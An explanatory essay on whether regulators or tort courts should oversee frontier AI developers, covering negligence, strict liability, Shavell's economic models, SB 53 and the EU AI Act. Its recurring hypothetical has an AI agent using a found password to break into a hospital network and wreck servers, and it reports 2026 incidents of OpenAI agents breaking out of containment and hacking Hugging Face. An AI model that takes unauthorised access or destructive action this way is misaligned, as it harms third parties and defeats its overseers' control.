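# Regulators or courts: information and incentives in the oversight of AI

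## How do a regulator and a lawsuit each act on an AI developer?

Governments can use two main legal mechanisms to get AI developers to prevent harm. In agency regulation, a public body sets requirements, usually before any harm occurs, and enforces them with audits, licences or fines. In private litigation, injured people or firms sue, and a court can order the developer to pay for the damage. Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused, comes mostly from tort law, the law of civil wrongs. In the United States, judges make most tort law case by case, and each state has its own version, though a legislature can change it by statute. The debate over which mechanism governments should rely on more centres on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta are the usual examples.

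A hypothetical case could go to both a regulator and a court. A billing company pays a frontier developer to use an AI agent, a system that plans and carries out tasks on a computer without step-by-step instructions. The company uses the agent to chase unpaid invoices, including some owed by a hospital. When the hospital's payment portal locks the agent out, the agent comes across an old administrator's password, logs in and rewrites settings until forty servers are beyond repair. The hospital cancels three days of operations and loses $4 million in equipment and income. It never bought anything from the developer or agreed to any terms with it.

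### Why the developer might not prevent this anyway

The hospital's loss is what economists call an externality, a cost that falls on people other than those who decide to create it. Suppose another month of testing would have cost the developer $1 million and spared outsiders $3 million in expected damage. The testing would leave society $2 million better off, but a developer that pays for none of the damage saves $1 million by skipping it. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil treats this as the core policy problem of frontier AI and gives the textbook remedy, which is to make whoever generates the cost bear it. Some developers take precautions without any legal push. But a law professor and two AI-policy researchers point out in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) that a careless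 competitor can weaken their reasons for doing so.

The developer also knows more about its system than an outside overseer does, a gap called information asymmetry. The developer has the test logs and the engineers who ran the tests, while the hospital has forty dead servers, and an official or a juror starts with even less. But the developer's own knowledge has large holes in it. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) describes a modern AI model as largely opaque to human understanding, a vast array of numbers instead of the functions that programmers wrote by hand in older software. So the developer often knows too little about its system, and the overseer knows even less. Officials face this gap when they write a requirement and check compliance, and a court faces it after something has gone wrong.

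### The agency route

A regulator's work begins before the hospital has any trouble. A legislature passes a statute that either sets the safety requirements or tells an agency to set them. Suppose the developer must test, before release, whether an agent will use passwords that nobody gave it, and must keep the results. Officials can ask for the results, send in auditors or, where the statute sets up a licensing regime, withhold permission to release the agent until they are satisfied. Van der Merwe and colleagues have licences in mind for activities such as developing systems that are especially likely to threaten national security, so an invoice-chasing agent might well not need one.

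If the developer skips the test, it breaks the law on the day it releases the agent, even if every server in the hospital is still running. The agency can fine it for that alone, and an egregious breach can bring criminal penalties. The European Union already works this way in part. Its AI Act lets regulators fine companies that fail to disclose certain AI interactions or to label AI-generated content properly, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (August 2026). Neither breach requires anyone to have been injured. American developers face much less regulation. California and New York require frontier developers to have safety frameworks and report incidents, but Ramakrishnan calls the oversight of their work "anemic and haphazard".

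The fine goes to the government, so the hospital has to recover its $4 million some other way. If the developer ran the test, the agent passed, and the servers failed anyway, the agency has no breach to punish because the developer complied. It can still tighten the requirement for the next release.

### The court route

A lawsuit can begin only after there is damage. The hospital can then sue for its own loss, and a patient whose condition worsened during the three days could bring a separate claim. A researcher who had warned of exactly this failure could not sue, because it did not harm him.

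The hospital has to decide whom to sue. Responsibility may lie with the developer, a cloud provider that hosts the model, the billing company that deployed the agent or the employee who gave it the task, and a court can divide it among them. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an essay in the policy analyst Dean Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, explains that software firms usually disclaim liability in the terms that customers accept. Such terms complicate matters for parties that agreed to them, as the billing company probably did, but they don't affect the hospital's claim because it never agreed to any.

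The hospital's most likely claim is negligence, which covers only harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. FindLaw's *What Are the Elements of Negligence?* lists four elements the hospital must prove: duty, breach, causation and damages.

Duty means that the developer owed the hospital some care. Tort law gives everyone a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people's bodies or property, and a developer owes it to anyone its work foreseeably puts at risk, customer or not. A judge, not a jury, decides whether the duty exists, according to LegalFix's *Elements of Negligence Claim or Cause of Action*, a guide for the public. Ruined servers are property, so the hospital should be able to establish a duty. It might not if the agent had only jammed the appointment system for three days and left the machines intact, because the loss would then be purely financial, and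 Ramakrishnan notes that negligence law protects against such losses only in narrow circumstances. For some computer intrusions, he argues, courts would have to borrow from the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking statute, to create a duty that negligence law does not yet contain.

To decide whether there was a breach, the jury compares what the developer did with what a reasonably prudent person would have done, weighing the foreseeable risks, the gravity of the possible harm and the burden of adequate safeguards, according to AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability*. The jury will have to decide whether a prudent developer would have tested for the use of stray passwords. It will hear from experts and learn what other developers do. It may also see the developer's internal messages, because each side can compel the other to hand over documents and testimony before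 trial, in a stage called discovery.

Sometimes the accident itself is evidence. The law professor Anat Lior told Axios that if an autonomous vehicle runs a red light, a court may reasonably infer fault without access to the underlying data. Ramakrishnan wants courts to build this idea into the law on AI models. Under his proposal, the hospital could get its case to the jury by showing that the agent did something that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person had done it. Breaking into a hospital network would presumably qualify.

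To prove causation, the hospital first has to find out that an AI agent was behind the login, which victims of an AI-assisted intrusion may never do. It then has to show that the developer's carelessness more likely than not caused the damage to its servers. The Justice Speakers Institute points out that courts already handle complex causal chains in cases about chemical exposures and the side effects of drugs. The developer will reply that the hospital left an old password active and that the billing company gave the agent too much freedom. If a criminal had steered the agent into the network, the developer would have a further defence, because courts now tend not to hold a defendant liable when a third party misused its product in a way that it could not have foreseen.

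The damages are the $4 million. A court may add punitive damages, a sum above the victim's loss meant to punish or deter, but long-standing doctrine reserves these for malice or recklessness. A jury would probably never consider the hospital's case, because the parties settle the vast majority of viable tort claims before judgment. Claims that reach judgment often take several years, and occasionally decades. The amount the hospital receives will depend mostly on what both sides think a jury would have decided.

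### Negligence, strict liability and product liability

According to Ramakrishnan, negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law. Two other kinds might apply, and each would change what the hospital has to prove.

Strict liability is liability for harm caused, however careful the defendant was. The hospital would still have to show that the developer's activity caused the damage, but not that the developer tested too little or was otherwise careless. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives the examples of a neighbour who keeps a pet tiger and someone who blasts with dynamite nearby. They pay for the injury even if they took reasonable precautions, because the law treats such activities as abnormally dangerous. He would treat the development of frontier AI in much the same way. But courts are reluctant to add to the list of abnormally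 dangerous activities, and they typically refuse to hold a manufacturer strictly liable in this way once the dangerous object has left its possession. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to hold AI makers strictly liable under current law if they see AI as socially useful.

Product liability law covers harm from defective products. It draws on both tort and contract law, as Brookings' *Products liability law as a way to address AI harms* explains, and mixes strict tests with negligence-like ones. The hospital would have to show that the agent was defective. The tort scholar Catherine Sharkey considers this the great merit of product liability, and her *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contrasts defects in the product with the developer's often opaque practices. The contrast is less sharp than it sounds, because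 an agent that uses stray passwords probably has a design flaw, and many American courts test for a design defect by weighing risk against utility. The hospital would then again have to prove something close to negligence.

It is also unclear whether an AI model counts as a product, since no state court has clearly settled the question for software in general. Even if it does, product liability would not cover the hospital's loss if the developer had never sold the agent and it had escaped during an internal trial. European law will become more definite in December 2026, when a separate EU directive will make it easier for people to claim compensation for harm from defective commercial AI software.

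### Before or after, public or private, standard or rule

Oversight of an AI developer can be public or private, apply detailed rules or a general standard, and act in advance or afterwards. These features can easily be combined in different ways. People often use "regulation" to mean one combination, detailed public rules that apply in advance, and "litigation" to mean another, private claims that apply a general standard afterwards.

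An agency can require a test before any harm occurs. If the hospital's servers later fail, it can investigate, discover that the developer skipped the test, and fine the developer. Legal writers would call the testing requirement *ex ante* (before the event) regulation and the fine an *ex post* (after the event) penalty. A lawsuit always comes after the harm, but its supporters want it to change what developers do beforehand. Weil says the expectation of liability, more than any actual award, has to shape the companies' decisions.

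Public officials can also enforce the law through the courts. A state attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, can sue the developer on the state's behalf in the same courthouse as the hospital. More than a dozen attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the July 2026 incident in which its agents hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, and these requests may or may not lead to a suit. Ryan Clarkson, whose firm has brought several lawsuits against AI providers, told Axios that firms like his can act almost like "private attorneys general", but he represents clients, not the state.

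Courts mostly apply general standards, such as "take reasonable care", and somebody has to decide later what the standard required. Agencies mostly write detailed rules, such as "test for the use of stray passwords before release". But a federal bill that Ramakrishnan cites, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce a duty on AI developers to "prevent and mitigate foreseeable harm to users", which is as general as anything in tort law. (The hospital was not a user, so the duty as worded would not cover it.) Courts also use detailed rules. If the developer broke a testing rule meant to prevent this sort of damage, a court will often treat the violation as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence. Compliance, by default, counts in the developer's favour but does not settle the matter.

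### Who holds which position

Van der Merwe and colleagues wrote in May 2024 that, if they had to choose between administrative regulation and tort law for governing frontier AI, they would probably choose regulation. They see tort law as a stopgap until regulation arrives and a supplement to it afterwards. Weil replied that August, arguing that strict liability should be central. Legislatures would enact it in advance, along with insurance requirements and wider use of punitive damages. Regulation would fill the gaps in liability, for example where a developer cannot protect its models from hacking by a foreign state.

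In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (April 2025), Dean Ball opposes a central government regulator and also does not want judges and juries to write the first substantive standards for frontier development. He would leave the courts a large role in harms from the everyday use of AI. He proposes that developers be free to seek certification from private bodies that the government licenses, in return for some protection from lawsuits. Four months after the joint essay, Ramakrishnan argued in the *Wall Street Journal* for building on tort law because detailed regulation might be premature. By 2026 he thought that highly dangerous capabilities were emerging, and he now calls advance regulation urgent, while still defending negligence as the right foundation for whatever the courts do.

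## What does economic theory say should decide between them?

Weil, van der Merwe and Ball disagree about facts, such as how much an agency can know about a frontier system, and about how much weight each fact should carry. Economists studied the second question decades before frontier systems existed. The usual starting point is *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983) by Steven Shavell, a professor of law and economics at Harvard. The paper treats liability and regulation as two tools for controlling accident risks and names four factors that favour one or the other.

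### The four factors

One factor is who knows more about the risk. If a firm knows better than any official how dangerous its activity is and what it would cost to make it safer, liability makes sense, because it leaves the decision to the firm and charges it for the harm. Sometimes officials know more, for example when it takes epidemiologists to notice that a chemical causes cancer, and a rule then lets officials act on that knowledge.

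Another factor is whether the injurer can pay. A company with $300 million that might do $1 billion of damage has no financial reason to worry about the last $700 million, because it can't lose more than it has. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. This favours regulation, which can require precautions however much money the company has. A low chance that anyone will sue also favours regulation. Victims may each lose too little to hire a lawyer, fall ill twenty years after the exposure, or never learn who was responsible.

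Administrative cost usually favours liability, because courts act only after harm occurs, while an agency must also check firms that will never hurt anyone. But litigation is expensive. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) cites estimates that running the liability system costs a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim.

Shavell thought the law already followed these factors, very roughly. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell 1983) gives the example of someone who chops down a tree and hits the neighbour's garage. Tort law handles such cases, where no agency could know much about the particular tree, the neighbour knows whom to sue, and the person responsible can probably afford the damage. Carrying explosives through a tunnel is different, because the danger is obvious and an explosion could easily cost more than the carrier owns.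 A frontier AI developer may know more about its risks than an agency does, like the person with the tree, and also be able to cause more damage than it can pay for, like the explosives carrier. These factors alone therefore don't determine whether courts or regulators should oversee it.

*Restraining ChatGPT*, a December 2023 paper by Roee Sarel, who teaches law and economics at the University of Hamburg, applies this theory to the chatbot. Sarel imagines a lawyer, Jack, who asks ChatGPT how American and European law treat someone who unknowingly buys a stolen phone. Its answer, that they are much the same, is wrong. Jack uses it in a brief, and his client suffers a loss. Jack accepted OpenAI's terms of service, but his client had no say in them, so the client's loss is an externality.

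In Sarel's view, differences in knowledge favour liability over regulation, because the technology moves faster than officials can follow and developers know which precautions their own code allows. Administrative costs also favour liability, because AI services cross borders, developers could move their servers to a more lenient country, and each government is tempted to let the others do the regulating. Ability to pay favours liability too, provided the developer is rich enough to cover the harm. Only the risk that victims won't sue favours regulation. Misinformation may harm many people slightly, and by the time anyone sues, the system may have learned the right answer and the evidence of the wrong one may be gone.

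Three of the four factors favor the same side, but a very low chance of suit can outweigh the other three together. The answer also depends on the harm. The hospital with the ruined servers has a large, immediate loss and will sue if it can find out what happened. Shavell's model helps show how much one factor has to change before it outweighs another.

### The model

A firm spends an amount x on care. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, and each extra dollar of care reduces it by less than the one before. An accident does harm h. The socially best level of care minimizes the total of care and expected harm, x + p(x)h. A firm should therefore keep spending until the last dollar of care prevents one dollar of expected harm, and a firm whose accidents would do more harm should spend more.

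Each firm knows the harm, h, that it could cause. The regulator knows only how h varies across firms, so it has to set one standard for all of them. The best standard is the level of care that would suit a firm with average h. Safer firms then spend too much on care, and more dangerous ones spend too little.

Under liability there is no standard. Each firm chooses the x that minimises x + p(x)·q·min(h, y), where q is the chance that it will face a suit and y is the value of its assets. The term min(h, y) means the smaller of the two, since a firm cannot pay out more than it has. If suit is certain and the firm can pay for everything, its private calculation is the same as society's and it takes exactly the right care. Otherwise it takes too little. Dangerous firms will still take more care than safe ones, up to the point where the harm exceeds their assets. (Shavell assumes strict liability,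 but says that negligence would leave the results much the same.)

An example with invented figures, in millions of dollars, illustrates this. A firm that spends x on care has an accident with probability p(x) = 0.1·e^(−x/10), so the chance is 10% with no care and falls by a little under two-thirds with every further 10 spent. An accident would do harm h of 200 at half the firms and 1,000 at the other half. The ideal spending on care is then 10·ln(h/100).

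| | Care by firms with h = 200 | Care by firms with h = 1,000 | Average social cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 6.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| One standard for all | 17.9 | 17.9 | 27.9 |
| Liability, q = 0.8, ample assets | 4.7 | 20.8 | 25.2 |
| Liability, q = 0.5, ample assets | 0 | 16.1 | 28.0 |
| Liability, q = 0.5, assets of 300 | 0 | 4.1 | 45.4 |
| Both, q = 0.5, ample assets | 6.9 | 16.1 | 26.5 |
| Both, q = 0.5, assets of 300 | 17.9 | 17.9 | 27.9 |

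When half of all victims sue, the standard and liability have almost the same average cost, at 27.9 and 28.0. The standard makes the safer firms spend 11 more on care than they should. Under liability, those firms spend nothing on care, because even the first dollar would reduce their expected damages by only a dollar. If 80% of victims sue, liability has a clearly lower average cost than the standard. If half sue but firms own only 300, the dangerous firms under liability spend 4.1 on care and have a 6.7% chance of an accident, when the ideal is 1%, and liability's average cost rises to 45.4.

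The regulator in this example cannot tell one firm from another, but it knows exactly what care achieves and how many firms of each type there are. A regulator that guessed wrong and set the standard at 30 would raise the average cost to 33.0, and one that set it at 8 would raise it to 35.0. Both results are worse than liability with half the victims missing, as long as the firms can pay.

### Why use both, and why the standard then falls

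Suppose firms have ample assets, half of all victims sue, and a regulator also sets a minimum level of spending. The threat of lawsuits already makes the dangerous firms spend 16.1, so the regulator can set the minimum at 6.9, which suits the safer firms. Average cost falls to 26.5, lower than with either lawsuits or regulation alone.

The minimum can be this low because fewer firms depend on it. If there were no lawsuits and the regulator cut the standard from 17.9 to 6.9, the dangerous firms would also take less care, causing serious harm. When the dangerous firms face liability, only the safer firms reduce their care in response to the cut. Shavell describes liability as partly making up for the lower standard.

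This stops working when liability is too weak. With assets of 300, the dangerous firms would spend only 4.1 on care without a standard, so the regulator has to keep the standard at 17.9 and the lawsuits change nobody's behaviour. If every victim sues and every firm can pay, liability alone is enough. Using both is best between these extremes. Shavell's example has the same pattern. Firms in it could cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, and the best standard used alone requires $86.12 of care. The best standard falls to $70 when firms have $80,000 in assets and a 90% chance of being sued, and to $76 when they have $70,000 and a 65% chance. At $60,000 and 50%, it returns to $86.12 and liability adds nothing.

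The argument holds only if firms that meet the minimum standard remain liable. If compliance protected them from lawsuits, the dangerous firms in the example would drop to 6.9 along with everyone else, and the regulator would have to raise the standard back to 17.9. A proposal to protect certified developers from lawsuits, such as Ball's, therefore requires stricter certification than one that leaves them liable.

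The economist Patrick Schmitz thinks the case for joint use is weaker than it looks. In *On the Joint Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (2000), he proves that using both tools never beats using the better one alone when all firms are equally wealthy and courts raise damages to make up for victims who don't sue. If only half of all victims sue, for example, courts could double the damages for those who do. Firms with ample assets would then face the full expected harm, the average cost would be 25.0, and a standard could not improve on that. American courts don't scale damages this way now, but a legislature could change that.

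Schmitz also shows that using both the standard and liability can again be best if some firms are richer than others. Suppose every victim sues, but half the firms of each type own only 300 while the rest can pay any damages. The standard alone still costs 27.9 on average, liability alone costs 27.8, and the two together cost 27.3, with the standard set at 15.4. The rich, dangerous firms respond to the lawsuits, while the poor ones need the standard. Google and a small start-up can both release AI agents, so this version seems closer to the AI industry than one in which all firms have the same assets.

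None of these figures includes administrative costs. In Shavell's example, liability leaves about three accidents for every ten thousand firms. If the liability system cost $200 per accident, it would therefore cost an average of about six cents per firm. Inspections would have to cost very little for regulation to compete, though a regulator could save money by inspecting only a sample of firms.

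Sarel has further doubts about using both. A regulator that expects lawsuits to deter developers may neglect its own work. If regulation already works well, lawsuits add little besides legal costs. Developers will pass some of the cost on in higher prices, and small ones may leave the market. These objections are fair, but Shavell's model can't be used to estimate how large the effects would be, because it leaves out how agencies and markets behave.

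### When nobody knows what a court will demand

In Shavell's model, a firm knows what it will owe if it is sued. A developer facing a negligence claim can't know that, because it is hard to say in advance how much testing a jury would consider reasonable. *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen, 1987 working paper, published in the *American Economic Review* in 1990) models a firm in this position. In the model, the firm learns the court's standard of care only after an accident. It pays for the whole accident if its care was below the standard, and nothing if its care was above it.

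A little uncertainty about the court's standard makes firms too careful. The dangerous firm from the example ought to spend 23, but if the standard is equally likely to fall anywhere between 18 and 28, the firm spends about 25. This is because extra care noticeably improves its chance of avoiding liability altogether, as well as making an accident less likely.

Great uncertainty about the standard has the opposite effect. If the standard could be anywhere between 3 and 43 million, spending another million on care barely changes the firm's chance of escaping blame, and a firm that spent the right amount would escape it only half the time. The firm therefore spends about 21 million. Kolstad and colleagues gave genetic engineering as an example of great uncertainty and car accidents as an example of very little. AI in 2026 presumably involves great uncertainty too, as genetic engineering did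 in 1987.

A regulatory minimum can correct the shortfall in care, and again it should be lower than the level society wants. Suppose the firm believes that no court will accept less care than the regulator does. A minimum of 13 then rules out the most lenient courts, so the firm expects a standard between 13 and 43. Extra care now does more to protect the firm from blame, and it raises its spending to 23, the ideal level. A minimum of 23 would make it spend about 26. If the firm was already too careful, any minimum that changed its expectations would make matters worse, so the regulator has to know whether the firm is taking too little care or too much.

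The proof has a gap because it multiplies the firm's chance of losing in court by the average harm, although a firm may lose mainly when the harm is unusually large. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, a comment on the article, close the gap with two further assumptions. Courts must base damages on the harm expected beforehand, not the harm that occurred, and whatever shapes the court's view of proper care must not affect the probability of an accident. Schmitz raises the more basic problem that a regulator in this model could set the standard at the ideal level and do without courts. The model explains why liability might need a regulatory minimum, but the reason to have liability at all comes from Shavell's model, in which the regulator can't tell the firms apart.

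### Do the assumptions fit AI?

Shavell's basic model assumes that each firm knows exactly how much harm it might do, but AI developers don't know this. Suppose one of the dangerous firms in the example believes that it is a safe one. Even if suit is certain and its assets are unlimited, it will spend 6.9 on care, and the social cost will be 56.9, compared with 33.0 if it had known the truth. A regulator who knows only the averages can bring the cost down to 34.6 by setting a standard of 17.9. Developers therefore have to know enough to recognise when they are the dangerous firm, not just more than the regulator knows.

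Shavell considers a partial version of this problem, in which only the firm knows about one part of the potential harm and only the regulator knows about another, which it can't easily explain. The case for regulation is stronger when the regulator's part is larger than firms expect. An agency with classified information about cyberattacks might be in that position.

With a new AI system, nobody may know the risks. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) models this case and finds that neither regulatory approval nor compulsory testing is enough alone. Compulsory testing combined with liability comes close to the best possible outcome if tests are cheap, even when developers cannot pay for all the harm. In the May 2026 version, a tax on the expected harm fails because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator cannot see what each believes. The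 three economists propose that the regulator first decide whether a system can go straight to release or needs a limited trial, and after a trial decide whether to release or withdraw it. The two versions give different advice, but both rely on testing to produce the knowledge of risk that Shavell's firms had from the start.

The models also assume, explicitly in Schmitz's case, that one injurer's chance of an accident does not depend on anyone else's precautions. In the hospital case it does, since the developer, the billing company or the hospital might each have prevented the damage alone. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa (2007), in *Least-Cost Avoidance*, analyse accidents that either of two parties could prevent. If neither knows what precautions would cost the other, neither can predict whom a court will blame. Each party's care also protects the other from liability, so both take too little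 care. A fine avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on an accident. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa admit that they are comparing real liability rules with an ideal regulator that no private interest has captured.

Accidents can also be linked because many customers use the same model. Ten firms with $300 million each could pay for one $200 million accident apiece, but if a single flaw in one developer's model caused all ten accidents, a developer with $300 million could not cover the $2 billion in harm. The social cost of relying on liability would then be closer to the 45.4 in the table.

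Finally, a court has to be able to put a monetary value on the harm. Shavell thinks liability has an advantage over a pollution tax here, because a court can look at the damage that occurred, while regulators setting a tax have to estimate it beforehand. But while a court can easily value forty ruined servers, it would struggle to value lost trust in institutions, one of the harms that Sarel thinks false output from a chatbot could cause. If a court awards half the true harm, it weakens a developer's incentives as much as if half the victims had never sued. It could double the award to correct this, but only if it knew that the original figure was half the true harm. Where compensation can only be partial, as with death or serious injury, *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* finds that negligence liability alone is inefficient and that the best policy may combine it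 with regulation. That result applies to activities in which potential victims can affect their own exposure to the risk.

### The European proposals

The European Union was preparing to use both regulation and liability when Sarel wrote. It had proposed the AI Act, an AI Liability Directive on tort claims for harm from AI, and a revised Product Liability Directive, which is due to change European law in December 2026. Sarel concluded that the EU's approach did "not map neatly" onto the distinctions economists consider important.

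The AI Act sorts systems by how risky they are. In economic theory, risk justifies intervention only if there is also a market failure, such as an externality. If Jack relies on a bad answer and a judge reprimands him, his contract with OpenAI already covers that harm. His client's loss falls outside that contract, so it needs the law. Classifying systems by risk can fail to distinguish these two harms.

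Sarel also objected that the proposals tied a developer's liability to its regulatory duties. A developer might then do more than the regulation sensibly required, just to avoid lawsuits. In Shavell's model, combining regulation and liability helps partly because they act separately. Regulation sets a low minimum for everyone, and liability adds a threat of damages that grows with the harm.

Sarel expected that the AI Liability Directive would in practice have made liability strict for high-risk systems and left it fault-based for the rest. Economists would choose between those rules on other grounds. One is how each rule affects the amount of risky activity. Shavell points out that a firm that has taken reasonable care pays nothing under negligence for the accidents that still happen, so it has no reason to cut back on the activity that causes them. A developer in that position would deploy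 too many agents, however carefully it had tested each one. Under strict liability it would pay for those accidents too, so it would consider them when deciding how many agents to deploy. Another ground is whether victims could have prevented the harm themselves, as the hospital could have by deleting an old password, and a court can't determine that from a system's high-risk label.

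## Who knows enough about a frontier system to judge its safety?

Shavell's case for liability depends on firms knowing more about their own risks than officials do. Deciding how safe an AI system should be requires knowing what the system can do, how likely it is to cause harm, which precautions would prevent that harm, and what those precautions would cost. Developers, agencies and courts learn these things at different times, and the developer's informational advantage is much larger for some than for others.

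### Four kinds of knowledge

The developer is usually the first to find out what a system can do, because it runs tests during training and before release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes evaluations in which agents try to exploit weaknesses in software, with fewer safeguards than a released model would have, to help the company decide what protection the release needs. An agency learns the results if the developer reports them or lets officials run their own tests. A court learns what the system did to one plaintiff, often years later. But even the developer sees only what it thought to measure. In one OpenAI evaluation in July 2026, the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. The scores didn't show what the agents would do when they got stuck, which turned out to matter far more than whether they could solve the tasks.

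The likelihood of harm depends partly on conditions outside the company. In the hospital example, the developer may know how often its agents try stray passwords, and the hospital may know how many it has left active, but neither knows both. An agency that collected incident reports from every developer could estimate the overall rate of harm better than any one developer could. A court is badly placed to estimate it because it sees one accident and, unless the developer hands over its records, none of the many uses that caused no harm. People who know that an accident happened also tend to overestimate how predictable it was.

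Nobody yet knows much about which precautions work. The developer can experiment, and it finds out quickly when a fix fails. After agents caused an outage in its internal systems in early July, OpenAI's security team closed a known weakness, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the affected software. It finished by 8 July, but agents regained access to the internet the same day. An agency could compare the fixes that several developers have tried, which the developers may be unable to do because they keep this information from competitors. A court has the narrower task of deciding whether a particular missing precaution would have prevented a particular accident, which experts can often judge well afterwards.

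The developer's knowledge advantage is largest on the cost of precautions. It knows what its computing time is worth and what a month's delay would do to its market position. When it first disclosed the July incident, OpenAI (2026) said it was tightening its controls "at the cost of research velocity". An outsider would struggle to quantify that cost. Officials hear about such costs mainly from companies that have a reason to exaggerate them. A jury may eventually see the internal budgets, but only for the precaution in dispute.

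A jury in a negligence case needs some of each of the four kinds of knowledge. Under strict liability, the court can leave most of the calculation to the developer, which does it privately before release. The information argument for courts is therefore much stronger for strict liability than for negligence.

### Can a jury judge better than a regulator?

Weil bases much of his case against detailed regulation on the argument that agencies are in a worse position to understand frontier technology than the companies that train the models. Agencies would also have to keep rewriting their rules as the technology changed, and he argues that even capable regulators would make some rules too strict and others too lax. He accepts that a few rules would clearly be worthwhile, but thinks developers would probably follow those practices without them if they expected to pay for the harm they caused.

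*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan 2025) gives an example of how quickly a technical rule can become outdated. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a rough proxy for the next generation of powerful models. That September, the month the governor vetoed the bill, OpenAI released o1, which works through a problem before answering and does better with more time. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, yet it almost certainly fell below the threshold. An agency could have updated the number, but Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that even an expert agency would have found a good replacement.

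Weil also argues that a jury decides after a particular system has failed in a particular way, and that the failure is itself evidence of how risky the system was. The jurors don't need to be engineers, because each side will bring its own experts. A regulator has to estimate the same risk earlier and with less evidence. The jury in the hospital's case knows that a billing agent used a stray password, which an official writing rules in January could only have guessed might happen.

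Ball replies that judges and juries have no particular expertise in AI either. If courts set the first standards for frontier development, chance would determine both who wrote them and what they covered, since their subject would depend on the facts of whichever case arrived first. A verdict about stray passwords, for example, might be sound but give developers very little guidance on how to contain the next model. Ball adds that courts have awarded strikingly different damages for similar harms.

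The timing argument also has a problem unrelated to the jury's expertise. Liability has to influence decisions the developer makes before release, when the jury's evidence doesn't exist yet. The jury's better view of the risk helps only if the developer can predict it in January, when the regulator makes its own judgment.

Developers could make the prediction if they understood their systems, but they have large gaps in their knowledge, and Ball thinks it likely that nobody will ever close them completely. Ball and Ramakrishnan say that if a model develops dangerous properties, it will probably do so during training, when they are hardest to detect. Weil agrees that no one knows how to make arbitrarily capable systems safe. He uses this to argue against regulation, because no official could write rules that would guarantee safety, short of banning models above some level of capability. The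 same ignorance also weakens the case for liability. In the worked example based on Shavell's model, a dangerous firm that believed it was safe did worse under full liability than under the regulator's crude single standard.

Weil's proposal for punitive damages would also return the hardest estimate to the jury, which would have to decide how likely a system was to cause a catastrophe that didn't happen. He calls this a formidable challenge and says, with some justification, that regulators face it too whenever they decide how strict to be.

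### How can an agency find out more?

Ball and Ramakrishnan think the main job of frontier regulation, at least for now, may be to help the government and the public understand the risks. An agency can start on that job without knowing enough to tell engineers what to build. It takes expertise to specify a good test for deception, but very little to require a company to report when its agents break into somebody's computers.

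In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) recommend that regulators with limited expertise start mostly with broad principles, such as a duty to keep frontier systems safe and secure, and let developers propose how to meet them. Regulators and third parties would closely monitor how developers did so, and regulators would add more specific rules as they learned. This approach assumes that officials can judge whether a company's practices are adequate more easily than they can write detailed rules themselves. That seems plausible, just as an editor can spot a hole in an argument without being able to write the book. An agency that judges each developer's plan also avoids imposing a single standard on all of them, which was the weakness of Shavell's regulator. But Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that principles cost more to enforce and leave developers less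 certain about what they have to do.

Officials can examine a safety case, which is a developer's structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For the billing agent, the developer might claim that the agent will not enter a system without permission. The developer would support this with test results showing that the agent refuses to use passwords it finds, and with evidence that a monitor stops it if it tries. An official can then ask how many attempts the monitor missed, and whether anyone tested it on an agent that was trying to avoid detection. The developer, which knows more about the system, has to explain it. But an official who lacks the skill to find a mistake in the argument may still accept it, and officials can't examine evidence that the developer has overlooked.

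Reporting duties are a less expensive way for a regulator to get information. California's SB 53, which succeeded SB 1047 and has been in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. They must alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and send the office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using their models internally. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. The law defines critical incidents narrowly. A loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. Otherwise, the model must have deceived its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke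 this, and in a way that materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. Forty ruined servers probably wouldn't count on their own. SB 53 also gives the office no general power to search a developer's files, so it depends on what the developer recognises and reports.

The European Union has stronger powers. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to evaluate those models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Since August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to demand documents, conduct its own evaluation of a model, require access to the model and its source code, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Officials can therefore ask about things a developer has not volunteered, but they still have to know what to ask. The law applies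 to models that companies put on the European market, and it is unclear how far the Act covers a research prototype that never leaves the company.

The UK AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has expert testers but no statutory power to demand a model or block a release. It tests frontier models by agreement with their developers, often before release. The public can still learn a good deal about what models can do from its work. When OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, it cited the institute's earlier finding that models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were increasingly able to sustain long, multi-step cyber operations. But such a test could not show whether OpenAI's arrangements for isolating its agents were working.

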